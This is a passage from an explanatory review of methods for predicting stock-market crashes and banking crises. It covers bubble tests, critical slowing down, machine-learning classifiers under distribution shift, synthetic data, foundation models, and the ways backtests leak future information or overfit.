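If b is zero, the series is a random walk and its level doesn't affect its next move. If b is negative, the series tends to return to an average. If b is positive, the series is explosive, meaning that the further it has risen, the faster it tends to rise. The analyst tests whether b is significantly above zero. To find bubbles in a long record, the analyst takes each month in turn, runs the regression on samples that end in that month but start on different dates, and keeps the largest test statistic. The bubble begins when this statistic first exceeds its critical value,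 and ends when it falls back below.

Detection takes time because an explosive process starts slowly. Suppose a price is 10% above its fundamental value and the gap grows by 3% a month. The gap adds only 0.3 points to the first month's return, while ordinary noise is about 4 points. After two years the gap is 20% and adds 0.6 points a month, and after four years it is 41% and adds 1.2. Phillips, Shi and Yu also suggest ignoring very brief signals. With 140 years of monthly data, their rule requires a signal to last about seven months, which further delays a user who waits for confirmation.

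On US data from 1871 to 2010, the test detected the run-ups before the crashes of 1929 and 1987. It dated the dot-com bubble from late 1995 to the middle of 2001, so its signal began more than four years before the market peaked in 2000 and ended more than a year after. An investor who sold when the signal began would have missed most of the boom, and one who waited until it ended would have suffered much of the fall. The test also flagged some months in the crisis of 2008–2009, when prices were collapsing, because a rapid fall can look explosive too. Dating periods of unusual acceleration is useful to a regulator judging vulnerability, but the test has no parameter for when those periods will end.

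### How often do steep run-ups end in a crash?

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that bubbles can be identified. He defines a bubble as an irrational strong rise in prices that implies a predictable strong fall, and argues that there is no reliable evidence that such falls are predictable. People remember only the booms that ended badly.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) tested this view in *Bubbles for Fama*. They searched US industries from 1926 to 2014 for cases in which share prices had at least doubled within two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. Of the 40 cases they found, 21 were followed by a fall of 40% or more within the next two years.

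Fama was right that average returns were not unusually low after a run-up. The risk of a crash could still be high because industries that didn't crash often kept rising. If 21 industries lose 40% and 19 gain 44%, the average return is about zero. The probability of a crash rose steeply with the size of the run-up, from about 20% after a gain of 50% relative to the market to 53% after 100% and 80% after 150%. This is good evidence that a price path can reveal vulnerability to a crash, and the researchers found similar results in other countries. The cases are not independent, though, since several industries often boomed and crashed together.

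The timing of a crash was much harder to predict. In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices peaked on average about six months after the run-up met the definition, and rose another 30% in the meantime. An investor who bet against these industries immediately might have run out of money before the crash came.

Run-ups that crashed also tended to have higher volatility, more new share issues and faster price acceleration than those that didn't. The faster acceleration gives some independent support to the idea behind the log-periodic model, though not to its oscillations or the crash dates it predicts. Greenwood, Shleifer and You report that some of these features could have improved returns for an investor timing the exit. But they chose among several features using only 40 cases, so some of the improvement may be luck.

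### Do markets slow down before they tip?

Ecologists and climate scientists look for a different warning sign before a system passes a tipping point. Imagine a ball in a bowl that slowly becomes shallower. After each push the ball takes longer to roll back to the centre, and when the bowl is flat it doesn't return. This is called critical slowing down. In a simple version, x is the system's distance from its usual state:

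x tomorrow = r × (x today) + shock

The coefficient r is the autocorrelation, the correlation between one day's value of x and the next day's. As the tipping point approaches, recovery slows and r rises towards one. The variance of x is s²/(1 − r²), where s is the standard deviation of the shocks. If r rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, from 1.33s² to 5.26s². The expected warning is therefore a rise in both autocorrelation and variance.

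Rising variance alone doesn't identify a tipping point. If the shocks become twice as large while r stays at 0.5, the variance also quadruples, but the system recovers from each shock as quickly as before.

Guttal and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, looked for rising variance and critical slowing down (rising autocorrelation) before major crashes in three US indices, the German DAX and the British FTSE. Variance rose strongly, but they found no critical slowing down. They suggest that growing shocks crashed markets that were still far from a tipping point. This conflicts with the account in *Crashes as Critical Points*, in which the market itself becomes unstable. The evidence isn't decisive, because traders may remove the autocorrelation by trading on it, and there were few crashes to study. Guttal and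 colleagues propose using rising variability as a warning but caution that it can give false alarms.

Critical slowing down can also be hard to detect in simulations. In *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, it gave a warning before only three of 12 simulated collapses, and each warning came shortly before the collapse. A machine-learning classifier detected all 12 well in advance with no false alarms. But a stock market, unlike a simulation, can't produce as many collapses as a classifier needs to learn from.

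## Machine-learning classifiers: learning from few crashes in a changing market

Unlike a bubble detector, a machine-learning classifier doesn't need a theory of how prices behave before a crash. Its builder supplies inputs for a set of past dates, each labeled by whether a crash followed, and a training procedure searches for combinations of inputs that separate the pre-crash dates from the rest. The classifier can therefore find patterns that no theory predicts, but all its evidence about crashes comes from the few in its training data.

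### How a classifier learns from labelled dates

Each date becomes one row of a table. The row holds inputs available that evening, such as recent volatility and option prices, followed by a 1 if the date has the crash label and a 0 if it doesn't.

Many crash classifiers use boosted trees. A decision tree sorts rows of data with yes-or-no questions, such as whether volatility is above 2%. Boosting adds up the outputs of hundreds of small trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones.

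Suppose the table has 2,500 days, of which 25 are pre-crash. The model starts by giving every day a probability of 1%. The first tree then splits the days by volatility:

| Group | Days | Pre-crash days expected at 1% | Actual pre-crash days | Probability after one tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility above 2% | 200 | 2 | 15 | 1.38% |
| Volatility 2% or below | 2,300 | 23 | 10 | 0.97% |

The probabilities move only a little because the builder set the learning rate to 5%, so the model applies only a twentieth of each correction. The next tree is fitted to the remaining errors and may split on a different input. If volatility were the only input and the trees kept splitting it at 2%, the probabilities would approach the actual shares, 7.5% and 0.43%.

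A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sums through a nonlinear function, usually over several layers. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on the labelled rows.

Both methods reduce an average error over past rows. If credit spreads were high before the crashes in the table, either method will use them, even if they had nothing to do with the crashes.

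### Thousands of rows, a handful of crises

Over 25 years, the crash label in *ORCA* would mark roughly 56 dates. Because the label covers the next ten trading days, one sudden fall can mark ten dates in a row. At that rate, the 56 dates would come from only about six falls, and the rows for each fall would be nearly identical.

Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, offers a way to count how much independent information such a record contains. The method cuts the record into blocks long enough for each to be nearly independent of the next:

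block length = ln(n × C) / g

Here n is the number of days, g is the sum of the two daily switching probabilities (calm to crisis and crisis to calm), and C is one divided by the long-run share of the rarer regime. In the earlier example of three 20-day crises in 25 years, the switching probabilities are about 0.05% and 5%, so g is 0.0505. Crises take up about 1% of days, so C is about 104. The blocks must be 266 days long, which reduces 6,250 daily rows to 23 blocks. A less cautious count would give more blocks, but the data would still contain only three crises.

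Adding more stocks to the training data adds rows but not market-wide crises. The thousands of stocks that fell together in March 2020, for example, all belong to one crisis. Crashes in individual companies often have separate causes, so adding stocks does add cases for a model that forecasts them. That makes single-stock crashes easier to learn from than market crashes.

Simulations suggest that crises are also where extra data would help most. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FinStressTS*, generated artificial markets with known mechanisms and trained forecasting models on 100 to 1,200 time steps. Neural networks stopped improving after about 40% of the training data when the data had only volatility clustering or fat tails, but they were still improving at the larger sample sizes when the market switched between regimes. Researchers can simulate more regime switches, but the historical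 record has a fixed number.

### Three ways the market can change

Even a classifier trained on enough crises can fail in a market that differs from its training data. This difference, called distribution shift, takes three forms.

The inputs can change, which statisticians call covariate shift. In *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk*, Baichuan Li and Mengxiao Wang report that the average implied volatility of US stock options rose from 36% in 2015–2019 to 48% in 2020–2022. The median reached 80% in March 2020. Boosted trees can't extrapolate. If the highest split in any tree is at 60%, a stock at 80% gets the same score as one at 61%. Li and Wang suspect that such a shift explains why their boosted trees forecast monthly returns so badly in 2020–2022, with an out-of-sample R² of −7.9%, against −1.4% for linear models.

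Covariate shift is worse when a model has many inputs. Twenty inputs that can each be only high or low have more than a million possible combinations, while 25 years contain only about 6,250 trading days. Most combinations have never occurred, so a new crisis can easily produce one that isn't in the training data.

Crashes can also become more or less frequent, which is called label shift. The share of crash cases in Li and Wang's test data was 0.52% in the earliest period and 0.72% in the next. If crashes otherwise look the same as before, the analyst can correct each forecast by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new crash odds to the old. Here the ratio is about 1.39, so a probability of 5% becomes 6.8%. This correction doesn't change the ranking of cases, so the AUC stays the same.

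In concept shift, the same inputs come to predict a different outcome. The loop-counting detector in *Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress* is an extreme example, because it ranked almost every pair of windows in the wrong order on the Covid episode. Reversing its signal would have corrected the ranking, but a user in 2020 could not have known that in advance. Reversing it permanently would not have helped in the market fall of 2022, when its AUC was 0.515, about the same as guessing.

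Covariate shift shows up in the inputs, so an analyst can detect it before any crash occurs. Concept shift does the most harm to a crash classifier, but it takes the longest to detect because the analyst needs new crashes to check whether the inputs still precede them.

### How more crisis days raise the error

Poudel derives an identity for the case in which only the share of crisis days changes. Let p be the share of crisis days in the training data and q the share in the future. Let C be the model's error rate on calm days and K its error rate on crisis days. The overall error is a weighted average:

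training error = (1 − p) × C + p × K

future error = (1 − q) × C + q × K

Subtracting the upper line from the lower gives (p − q) × C + (q − p) × K, or

future error − training error = (q − p) × (K − C)

Suppose crisis days make up 5% of the training data and 40% of future data, and the model is wrong on 10% of calm days and 45% of crisis days. The training error is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 45% = 11.75%. The future error is 0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 45% = 24%. The increase of 12.25 points equals the rise in the share of crisis days (0.35) times the gap between the crisis and calm error rates (35 points).

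The error has doubled although the model is as good on each kind of day as before. The gap disappears if the future has the same share of crisis days as the training data, or if the model does equally well in both regimes, which most models probably don't. Wang, Fu and Fan (2023), in *Stock Price Predictability and the Business Cycle via Machine Learning*, trained 21 neural networks on expansions and tested them around US recessions between the 1970s and 2020. Fifteen of them had larger errors in recessions.

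The identity leaves out concept shift. If the next crisis differs from past ones and the error on crisis days rises from 45% to 60%, the future error is 30% instead of 24%. The identity accounts for 12.25 percentage points of the increase, and the new kind of crisis adds another 6. The identity also applies only to scores averaged over days, such as error rates, and not to the AUC, which compares pairs of cases.

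Poudel tested the idea on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. Five models, from logistic regression to a small neural network, forecast whether each index would rise or fall the next day. Each test trained the models on eight years of data and evaluated them on the next two, giving 84 windows. A regime-switching model classified each day as calm or crisis.

For each window, Poudel predicted the gap by multiplying the absolute difference between the future and training crisis shares by a measure of how easily a classifier could tell the two regimes apart. The predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the size of the actual gap. When Poudel used only the training data, the correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

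The correlation of 0.73 between the predicted and actual gaps is partly a result of how they were calculated. Poudel measured calm and crisis errors only on the later window, then weighted them by the training share for one figure and by the future share for the other. The actual gap is therefore the difference in shares times the difference in errors. The predicted gap contains the same difference in shares, and its other factor hardly varied, averaging 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the two gaps would be correlated even if the models' errors were random.

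The correlation of 0.08 is also weak evidence, but for a different reason. Poudel used the estimated chance of switching from calm to crisis in one day in place of the future crisis share. These quantities can be very different. In the regime-switching example, the market has a 1% daily chance of entering stress but spends 17% of its days there. The result is evidence against this particular estimate, and a more accurate forecast of the crisis share might do better. The models were also predicting daily direction, so neither figure measures how well they would have forecast crashes.

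Poudel's theoretical result is more general. Two markets could behave identically on calm days, yet during a crisis the same input could precede falls in one and rises in the other. A model trained only on calm days would learn the same rule in both markets, and that rule would be wrong during a crisis in at least one of them, however many calm days it was trained on. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, prove a similar limit for return forecasts. If the past may differ from the present by a given amount, no method can remove the resulting error in the worst case.

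### Twelve million option records

Li and Wang's study of US stock options from January 2015 to April 2026 shows several of these shifts in real data. It covers 12.36 million firm-days (one stock on one day) across 10,026 securities. They label a firm-day as positive if the stock's return over the next five trading days is below −3.09 × its daily volatility over the past year × √5. For a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, this is a fall of about 13%. After a turbulent year with a daily volatility of 4%, the stock must fall about 24%.

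The inputs describe each stock's options, including implied volatilities, the ratio of puts to calls and trading costs. A put gains value when the share price falls, and a call gains value when it rises. One input, the smirk, is the implied volatility of puts with strike prices well below the share price, minus that of calls with strike prices near the share price. A high smirk means insurance against a large fall is expensive.

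| Result | 2015–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day crash AUC, boosted trees | 0.706 | 0.561 | 0.665 |
| Five-day crash AUC, logistic regression | 0.670 | 0.531 | 0.652 |
| 21-day crash AUC, boosted trees | 0.586 | 0.615 | 0.623 |
| Effect of smirk on next month's return | −0.023 | −0.015 | −0.006 |
| Effect of smirk on return over three months | −0.026 | −0.014 | +0.016 |
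| Top predictor of next month's return | Options' sensitivity to volatility | Number of option contracts | Implied volatility of calls with high strike prices |

Li and Wang conclude from the five-day results that option prices help to forecast crashes in calm markets, when the causes are specific to each company, but not when economic shocks hit all companies at once. This is plausible, but their test is weak evidence for it. They trained on the first 80% of the firm-days in each period and tested on the last 20%, so the test data for 2020–2022 come from 2022, and the crash of March 2020 is in the training data. They also didn't test whether a model trained in one period works in the next, which is the hardest part of the problem.

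The 21-day test does include such moves. For each year from 2017 to 2026, Li and Wang trained the model on data that ended two years before the test year. In this more realistic test, the calm period had the lowest AUC of the three. The comparison isn't clean, because the two tests differ in horizon as well as training data, and the model for 2017 had only one year of training data.

The smirk's weakening link to returns is better evidence of concept shift. In 2015–2017, the fifth of stocks with the highest smirk lost 0.18% on average over the next month, while the fifth with the lowest gained 0.23%. In the regressions for 2015–2019, a smirk 10 points higher went with a monthly return 0.23 points lower. By 2023–2026, the effect had shrunk to 0.06 points and was no longer statistically significant. The difference between the two estimates is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to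 be due to chance. For three-month returns, the sign of the effect had reversed by 2023–2026.

Small investors may have caused this by buying many puts without special information, so that expensive puts no longer reflect informed pessimism. The mix of stocks also changed, and Li and Wang can't separate the two explanations with their data. Two related signals remained significant in all three periods: the gap between call and put volatilities near the share price, and the skewness of implied volatilities. Part of what a model learned in 2015 was therefore still useful a decade later.

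The change in the top predictors is harder to interpret. Li and Wang ranked inputs by shuffling each one and measuring how much the model's fit worsened. A different input came first in each period, but many of the inputs overlap, so small changes in the data can reorder them. The rankings also come from models of returns, not crashes. In 2020–2022 the boosted trees forecast returns worse than a constant would have, so the inputs they relied on most were not necessarily informative.

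### Retraining on recent data

One response to a changing market is to retrain the model often, using only recent data. Capponi and colleagues show that how much history to use depends on the model as well as the market. A flexible model needs more data than a simple one, so it must use older data that may no longer reflect the market.

They illustrate this with a relationship that is almost a straight line and drifts a little each period. Ignoring constants, the errors after training on k periods are

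linear model: 0.01 + 1/k + k × drift

flexible model: 1/k^(2/3) + k × drift

The 0.01 is an example value for the error from fitting a straight line to a slightly curved relationship. The term with k in the denominator is the error from limited data, and the last term is the error from outdated data. The table gives the window that minimizes each error.

| Drift per period | Linear: best window | Linear: error | Flexible: best window | Flexible: error |
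|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.030 | 197 | 0.049 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.012 | 3,121 | 0.008 |

The flexible model is better in the slowly changing market and worse in the quickly changing one. Capponi and colleagues found the same pattern in the returns of 17 US industries. During the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2008, a linear model trained on the latest 64 months beat a random forest trained on the full history in more than half the industries.

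Their remedy is to choose the model and the window together each month, using a tournament that compares candidates in pairs on past data. For each pair, the comparison extends further back only as long as older results agree with recent ones, allowing for noise. Over 1990–2016, this method had an out-of-sample R² of 0.049, measured against a forecast of zero, which was 14% higher than that of the best fixed window. In the 1990 recession, its R² was 0.027, compared with 0.009 for the shortest fixed window and negative values for the longer ones. It was only slightly ahead of the best long window in 2001 (0.125 against 0.117) and 2008 (0.041 against 0.039).

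Short training windows can also make a model erratic. *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices* (2025) found that neural networks became unstable when old data dropped out of a rolling window. Networks trained on a growing window, which keeps the old data, gave steadier results but adapted more slowly.

Short windows pose a more basic problem for crash classifiers because they may contain no crises. If crises occur at random an average of three times every 25 years, a 64-month window has a 53% chance of containing none. A classifier retrained on a window without crises would have only recent calm markets to learn from.

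### Giving crises more weight

Model builders often make each crash row count for more in training. In Li and Wang's five-day test, the weight is the number of ordinary rows divided by the number of crash rows. Crashes make up 0.52% of the rows, so each crash row counts as much as 191 ordinary ones. This stops the model from ignoring crashes, but it adds no new crashes to learn from. It also inflates the scores to between 10% and 30%, so they are no longer probabilities.

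Giving crisis days more weight can also prepare a model for a future with more of them. In the worked example of the identity, each crisis day would have to count 12.7 times as much as a calm day to raise the crisis share from 5% to 40%. Suppose this reweighting raises the model's error rate on calm days from 10% to 15% and lowers it on crisis days from 45% to 30%. Its overall error then falls from 24% to 21% if crises make up 40% of future days, but rises from 11.75% to 15.75% if they stay at 5%. Reweighting reduces the overall error only if crises exceed 25% of days, so the builder still needs to forecast how common they will be.

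Wang and colleagues tested a similar remedy by replacing part of the training data with the same amount of data from an earlier recession. This reduced the error in the next recession in only 11 of 21 comparisons. All three models trained on data from the recession that followed the 1973 oil embargo did worse in the 1980 recession, which tight monetary policy had caused. The recession data reduced errors outside recessions more often, in 16 of the 21 comparisons. These results suggest that data from one recession does little to help a model forecast during the next, although the models forecast the level of the S&P 500, not crashes.

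### Simulated crises

If history has too few crises, a generative model can produce artificial ones. *Scenario Augmentation for Rare Financial Events via Multimodal Latent Diffusion* (Arab Loodaricheh, Raja and SenGupta, 2026) does this for eight large US technology stocks, using a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. The paper splits the historical record into windows of five to eight days and labels a window as rare if its average loss on the worst days exceeds a threshold. Between 9% and 14% of windows met this criterion.

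Boosted trees trained on real data alone had AUCs of 0.924 to 0.934. Adding artificial rare windows raised these to between 0.953 and 0.960, while training on artificial data alone gave slightly lower AUCs than real data, at 0.905 to 0.930. But as Arab Loodaricheh and colleagues state, the label describes the same days as the inputs. The classifier therefore recognizes a bad week from that week's prices, which is much easier than forecasting one. Overlapping windows may also have raised the AUCs, because neighbouring windows share most of their days, and one could be in the training data while the other was in the test data.

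Cetingoz and Lehalle (2025) explain in *Synthetic Data for Portfolios* why artificial data can't replace missing history. A generative model inherits the errors of the sample it learned from, and drawing more data from it doesn't reduce them. Suppose three crises brought losses of 20%, 30% and 50%. Their average is 33.3%, with a standard error of 8.8 points. A million simulated crises with the same average and spread would reduce the apparent standard error to 0.015 points, but the true average could still easily be 25% or 42%.

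Simulation can help when its designer adds knowledge that the sample lacks. *Diffusion-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robust Portfolio Optimization under Stress Scenarios* (2025) describes a system that trains a trading program on artificial crashes whose severity the user can set, including crashes worse than any in the data. But the artificial crashes still follow the patterns of past episodes, so training on them offers little protection against a crisis that develops differently.

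### Pretrained forecasters

Time-series foundation models are the newest attempt to get around the shortage of data. Developers train these models, most of which are large neural networks, on many series from fields such as weather, energy and retail. A user can then forecast a new series without further training (zero-shot forecasting) or first train the model a little more on the new data (fine-tuning).

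Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested time series foundation models on daily stock returns from 94 countries and regions. For US stocks, zero-shot forecasts from Chronos, a large model, had an out-of-sample R² of −46.9% when given the past five days of returns and −1.4% when given the past 512. The R² of boosted trees stayed between −0.25% and −0.03%. Fine-tuning improved forecasts from short inputs but lowered the R² of the 512-day forecasts to −1.9%. Outside finance, Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning consistently improved forecasts on a range of general datasets.

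Training on financial data from the start worked better. Rahimikia and colleagues trained a smaller version of Chronos from scratch each year, using only data available by then. A portfolio that bought the stocks with this model's best forecasts and bet against those with its worst had a Sharpe ratio of 5.4, compared with 6.4 for boosted trees and 2.9 for zero-shot Chronos. Another model reached 7.6 after training on worldwide returns and company characteristics, and adding artificial series brought similar gains. These figures exclude trading costs, which matter greatly for a portfolio that changes daily. At a cost of 0.4%, every version in their cost comparison had a negative Sharpe ratio.

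*FinCast* (2025) reports that its foundation model for finance forecasts prices of stocks, currencies, futures and cryptocurrencies with a mean squared error 20% lower on average than that of other methods. The model's developers kept the test data out of its training, and warn that other foundation models may have been trained on some of the series used to test them.

Volatility is more predictable than returns, so it suits these models better. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compared nine of them with standard econometric models on 50 assets. Six never beat a simple regression on past daily, weekly and monthly volatility. Only the smallest, with fewer than a million parameters, beat the regression at every horizon, and its average loss at the one-day horizon was 1.6% lower. An equal-weighted average of its forecasts and the regression's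 was among the best forecasts for almost every asset.

None of these studies tests models on crash labels. Pretraining lets a model learn from many more time series, but the financial series include the same few worldwide crises, and a model probably can't learn much about how a market crash begins from a spike in electricity demand.

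## Testing on past data: why results look better than they are

Crashes are too rare to test a model by waiting for new ones, so almost all the evidence on crash models comes from backtests, which apply a model to past data as if the outcome were still unknown. A backtest is informative only if no information from after the forecast date influences the model. Leaks of later information are easy to overlook because their only visible effect is a better score. The best protection is a strictly forward test, in which the analyst goes through the data date by date, fits the model using only the information available on each date, and records its forecast before moving to the next.

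### How the future leaks into a test

Many machine-learning studies use cross-validation instead. In the five-fold version, the analyst shuffles the rows into five groups, trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats until every group has been the test set. The method works well when rows are independent, but the days before a crash closely resemble their neighbours. After shuffling, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of the two days next to a test day is in the training data.

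Suppose a crash label marks ten days in a row, and a model's only input is the date. For each test day, the model copies the label of the closest training date. In a shuffled test, it catches about nine of the ten days and gives about one false alarm per crash, although the date contains no information about whether a crash is coming. In a forward test, it can copy only labels that are already known, so it can't predict a new crash.

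Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, tested crisis models for 17 countries mainly with shuffled cross-validation, which they acknowledge uses data from the future to predict past crises. To limit this problem, they keep the two years before any one crisis in the same group. But a global crisis hits many countries at once, and data from different countries for the same year can still fall in different groups. A model could learn what 2006 looked like from British data and recognize the same year in Spanish data, especially as two of the inputs are averages over all the other countries. Bluwstein and colleagues chose this design because a forward test leaves too few crises for a reliable comparison. They also ran a forward test and report that their key results generally held.

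Crash labels depend on later prices, so they can leak future information into training even without shuffling. The lowest-point rule marked 12, 13 and 17 November 2026 as followed by a crash because of falls on the 19th and 20th. If an analyst simulates a forecast on the evening of the 18th and trains on all earlier rows, the training data include three crash labels that nobody could have assigned yet. A forward test has to leave out each row until its label is known. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, forecast crises that begin 5 to 12 quarters ahead, so for a forecast made in early 2006 they could generally train only on data up to early 2003.

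Overlapping forecast windows also make a test look larger than it is. Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues (2025) forecast 20-day averages in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets*, so forecasts from consecutive days share 19 of their 20 days. For their statistical tests, they kept only every 20th forecast, which reduced three and a half years of daily data to 43 observations.

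Preparing the inputs with the full record also leaks later information into the test. If an analyst rescales a share index so that its lowest value in the record is 0 and its highest is 1, the index equals exactly 1 on the day of the market's peak. A classifier can learn that a value of 1 comes before a fall, although nobody could have calculated that value on the day. Similarly, if credit shrinks after a crisis, a trend fitted to the whole record is lower in the years just before the crisis than one fitted to the data available then, so credit seems further above trend than it did at the time. Regime labels that use later returns also give the model information that was not yet available.

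A forward test recalculates all these quantities from past data alone. Aquilina and colleagues scaled their inputs with the mean and standard deviation of the training period. Beutel and colleagues estimated most trends from past data only, but needed some later data to start the trend in the first years of each series. *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning* combines several measures of stress into one index for each market and recalculates the weights every month without using later data.

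Statistical agencies revise figures such as GDP, sometimes years later, so a model that uses today's version of the 2006 data has information that nobody had in 2006. In *Answering the Queen*, Fouliard, Howell and Rey (2021) tested their warning system for France on both revised and first-published data. Its AUC was 0.98 on the revised data and 0.84 on the first-published data, with new false alarms in 2014 and 2018. But they couldn't get long enough series of first-published figures for GDP, credit or housing, so the second test used 122 variables instead of 244. They think the missing variables did more damage than the revisions. Repeating the test on revised data with the same 122 variables would separate the two effects. Models that use only market prices largely avoid the problem of revisions.

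Crisis labels can depend on hindsight too. Fouliard and colleagues took their crisis dates from a 2017 European database in which national authorities judged which episodes were systemic crises. France's troubles of 2011–2013 did not qualify, so the alarm their system gave beforehand counts as an error, though it would have counted as a success under a broader definition.

Beutel and colleagues used the same database but left out crises that came entirely from abroad, because a model with domestic inputs could hardly have foreseen them. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a user can't know in advance where the next crisis will come from. Forward testing alone doesn't remove this hindsight, so the analyst has to decide which events count as crises before seeing any results, and should then repeat the test with other published crisis dates.

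### How a long search finds a lucky indicator

Suppose an indicator is unrelated to crashes but is on 20% of the time. The probability that it is on before exactly four of five independent crashes is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8, or 0.64%, and the probability that it is on before all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. The probability that it catches at least four is therefore about 0.7%. An analyst who had tested only this indicator would have good reason to take such a result seriously.

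If the analyst tests 100 such indicators, all independent, the probability that at least one catches four or more crashes is 1 − 0.9933¹⁰⁰, or 49%. The analyst could also make 100 attempts with only five indicators, by trying each with five crash labels and four alarm thresholds. Many of these combinations would give similar results, so the chance of at least one catching four or more by luck would be lower than 49%, but the analyst may not think of them as separate attempts.

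One correction is to require stronger evidence as the number of attempts grows. To keep the overall chance of a false discovery at about 5% after 100 attempts, each indicator's result must have no more than a 0.05% probability of occurring by luck. An indicator then needs a perfect record to qualify, and predicting four crashes out of five is not enough.

David Bailey, a mathematician, and Marcos López de Prado, a specialist in quantitative investing, call the general problem backtest overfitting. They argue that readers can't judge a backtest without knowing how many versions the researchers tried, and they devised a "deflated" Sharpe ratio that adjusts for that number. The adjustment can be large. If 100 independent strategies with no real merit each run for five years, their measured annual Sharpe ratios have a standard error of about 1/√5, or 0.45. The best of the 100 will on average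 be about 2.5 standard errors above zero, which is a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1.

An analyst can also run 100 forward tests and publish only the best, so forward testing doesn't solve this problem. New crashes would expose an indicator that had merely been lucky, since it still has only a 0.7% chance of catching at least four of the next five, but five crashes may take decades to arrive. Researchers can also try fewer indicators. To limit this kind of data-mining, Beutel and colleagues chose their variables on economic grounds before testing them.

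### Why studies of banking crises disagree

Researchers have compared machine learning with simpler models most extensively in work on banking crises, and their results conflict. Beutel and colleagues compared four machine-learning methods with logit, a regression that converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Their data cover 22 crises in 15 advanced economies between 1970 and 2016. Starting in the third quarter of 2005, they re-estimated each model and made a new forecast every quarter.

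They scored the models by "relative usefulness". When missed crises and false alarms matter equally, this is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always or never giving an alarm. The table shows the results with all ten variables, including credit, house prices and the current account.

| Model | In-sample | Out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.511 | 0.605 |
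| Decision tree | 0.674 | 0.126 |
| Random forest | 0.990 | −0.003 |
| Nearest neighbours (copies the most similar past cases) | 0.955 | −0.062 |
| Support vector machine (draws a curved boundary between cases) | 0.930 | −0.186 |

The random forest fit the past data almost perfectly but was useless afterwards. Its high in-sample score was a warning sign, because crises depend partly on chance. Suppose the true probability of a crisis is 80% in half of all quarters and 20% in the other half. Someone who knew this and gave an alarm in every high-risk quarter would catch 80% of the crises and have a false-alarm rate of 20%, for a score of 0.6. A model that scores 0.99 on such data must have memorized which quarters happened to have crises.

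There is also reason to be cautious about logit's lead over the other models. Logit did better out of sample than in-sample, which suggests that the test period, dominated by the global crisis of 2007–2008, suited it. The results also depended on the inputs. With only macroeconomic variables such as GDP and inflation, every model, including logit, scored below zero. When Beutel and colleagues used growth rates instead of gaps from trend, nearest neighbours beat logit on the set of credit and asset-price variables.

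Bluwstein and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using a much longer record. In their shuffled test, extremely randomized trees performed best. This method is a relative of the random forest that chooses its split points partly at random. It had an AUC of 0.870, against 0.822 for logit. With the threshold set to catch 80% of pre-crisis years, its false-alarm rate was 18%, compared with 31% for logit.

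That difference would matter to a regulator, although most alarms would still be false. About 7.6% of the country-years in the data come one or two years before a crisis, or 76 in every 1,000. Both models would catch about 61 of those 76. The trees would also give about 166 false alarms and logit about 286, so about 27% of the trees' alarms would be correct, compared with 18% of logit's.

Fouliard and colleagues combined 26 models and adjusted the weights as results came in. In the simplest version of their method, a model's weight is proportional to e^(−η × past loss), where the loss is the sum of its squared errors and η sets how fast the weights change. If η is 1 and two models have losses of 1 and 3, their weights are 88% and 12%. The system learns slowly because it can take three years to find out whether a crisis followed a given quarter within that time.

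The French version was trained on the crisis that began in 1991. Its estimated probability of a coming crisis rose sharply in the first quarter of 2005, three years before the next one, and the system also gave an early signal in Britain. Apart from the data revisions, this was a forward test of the forecasts. But each country provided only one earlier crisis to learn from and one later crisis to predict. If each of the 244 variables were on 20% of the time, about 49 would be on at the right time for a single training crisis by luck. The results also depended heavily on how the models were combined, with the AUC for France ranging from 0.70 to 0.98 across four methods.

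| | Beutel and colleagues | Bluwstein and colleagues | Fouliard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 15 countries, 1970–2016 | 17 countries, 1870–2016 | 7 countries, 1985–2019 |
| Crisis dates | European database, plus US and Japan | Macrohistory Database | European database, plus US |
| Warning period | 5–12 quarters ahead | 1–2 years ahead | Up to 12 quarters ahead |
| Main test | Forward from 2005 | Shuffled cross-validation | Forward from 2002 |
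| Best performer | Logit | Extremely randomized trees | Weighted average of models |

Differences in how studies define a crisis explain little of the disagreement over which method is best. The studies by Beutel and colleagues and by Fouliard and colleagues use mostly the same crisis dates. When Beutel and colleagues switched to another well-known crisis database, the scores changed more than in any of their other checks. Most models did worse, but the logit model with all the variables still had the highest usefulness.

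How researchers split their data also helps explain why results look better than they are. Beutel and colleagues argue that cross-validated scores are often closer to in-sample scores than to scores from genuine forecasts, which favours flexible models. They point to a 2018 study by Alessi and Detken in which a random forest had a cross-validated AUC of 0.94, against 0.84 and 0.93 for two versions of logit. But the split can't be the whole explanation, because Bluwstein and colleagues' results generally held in a forward test.

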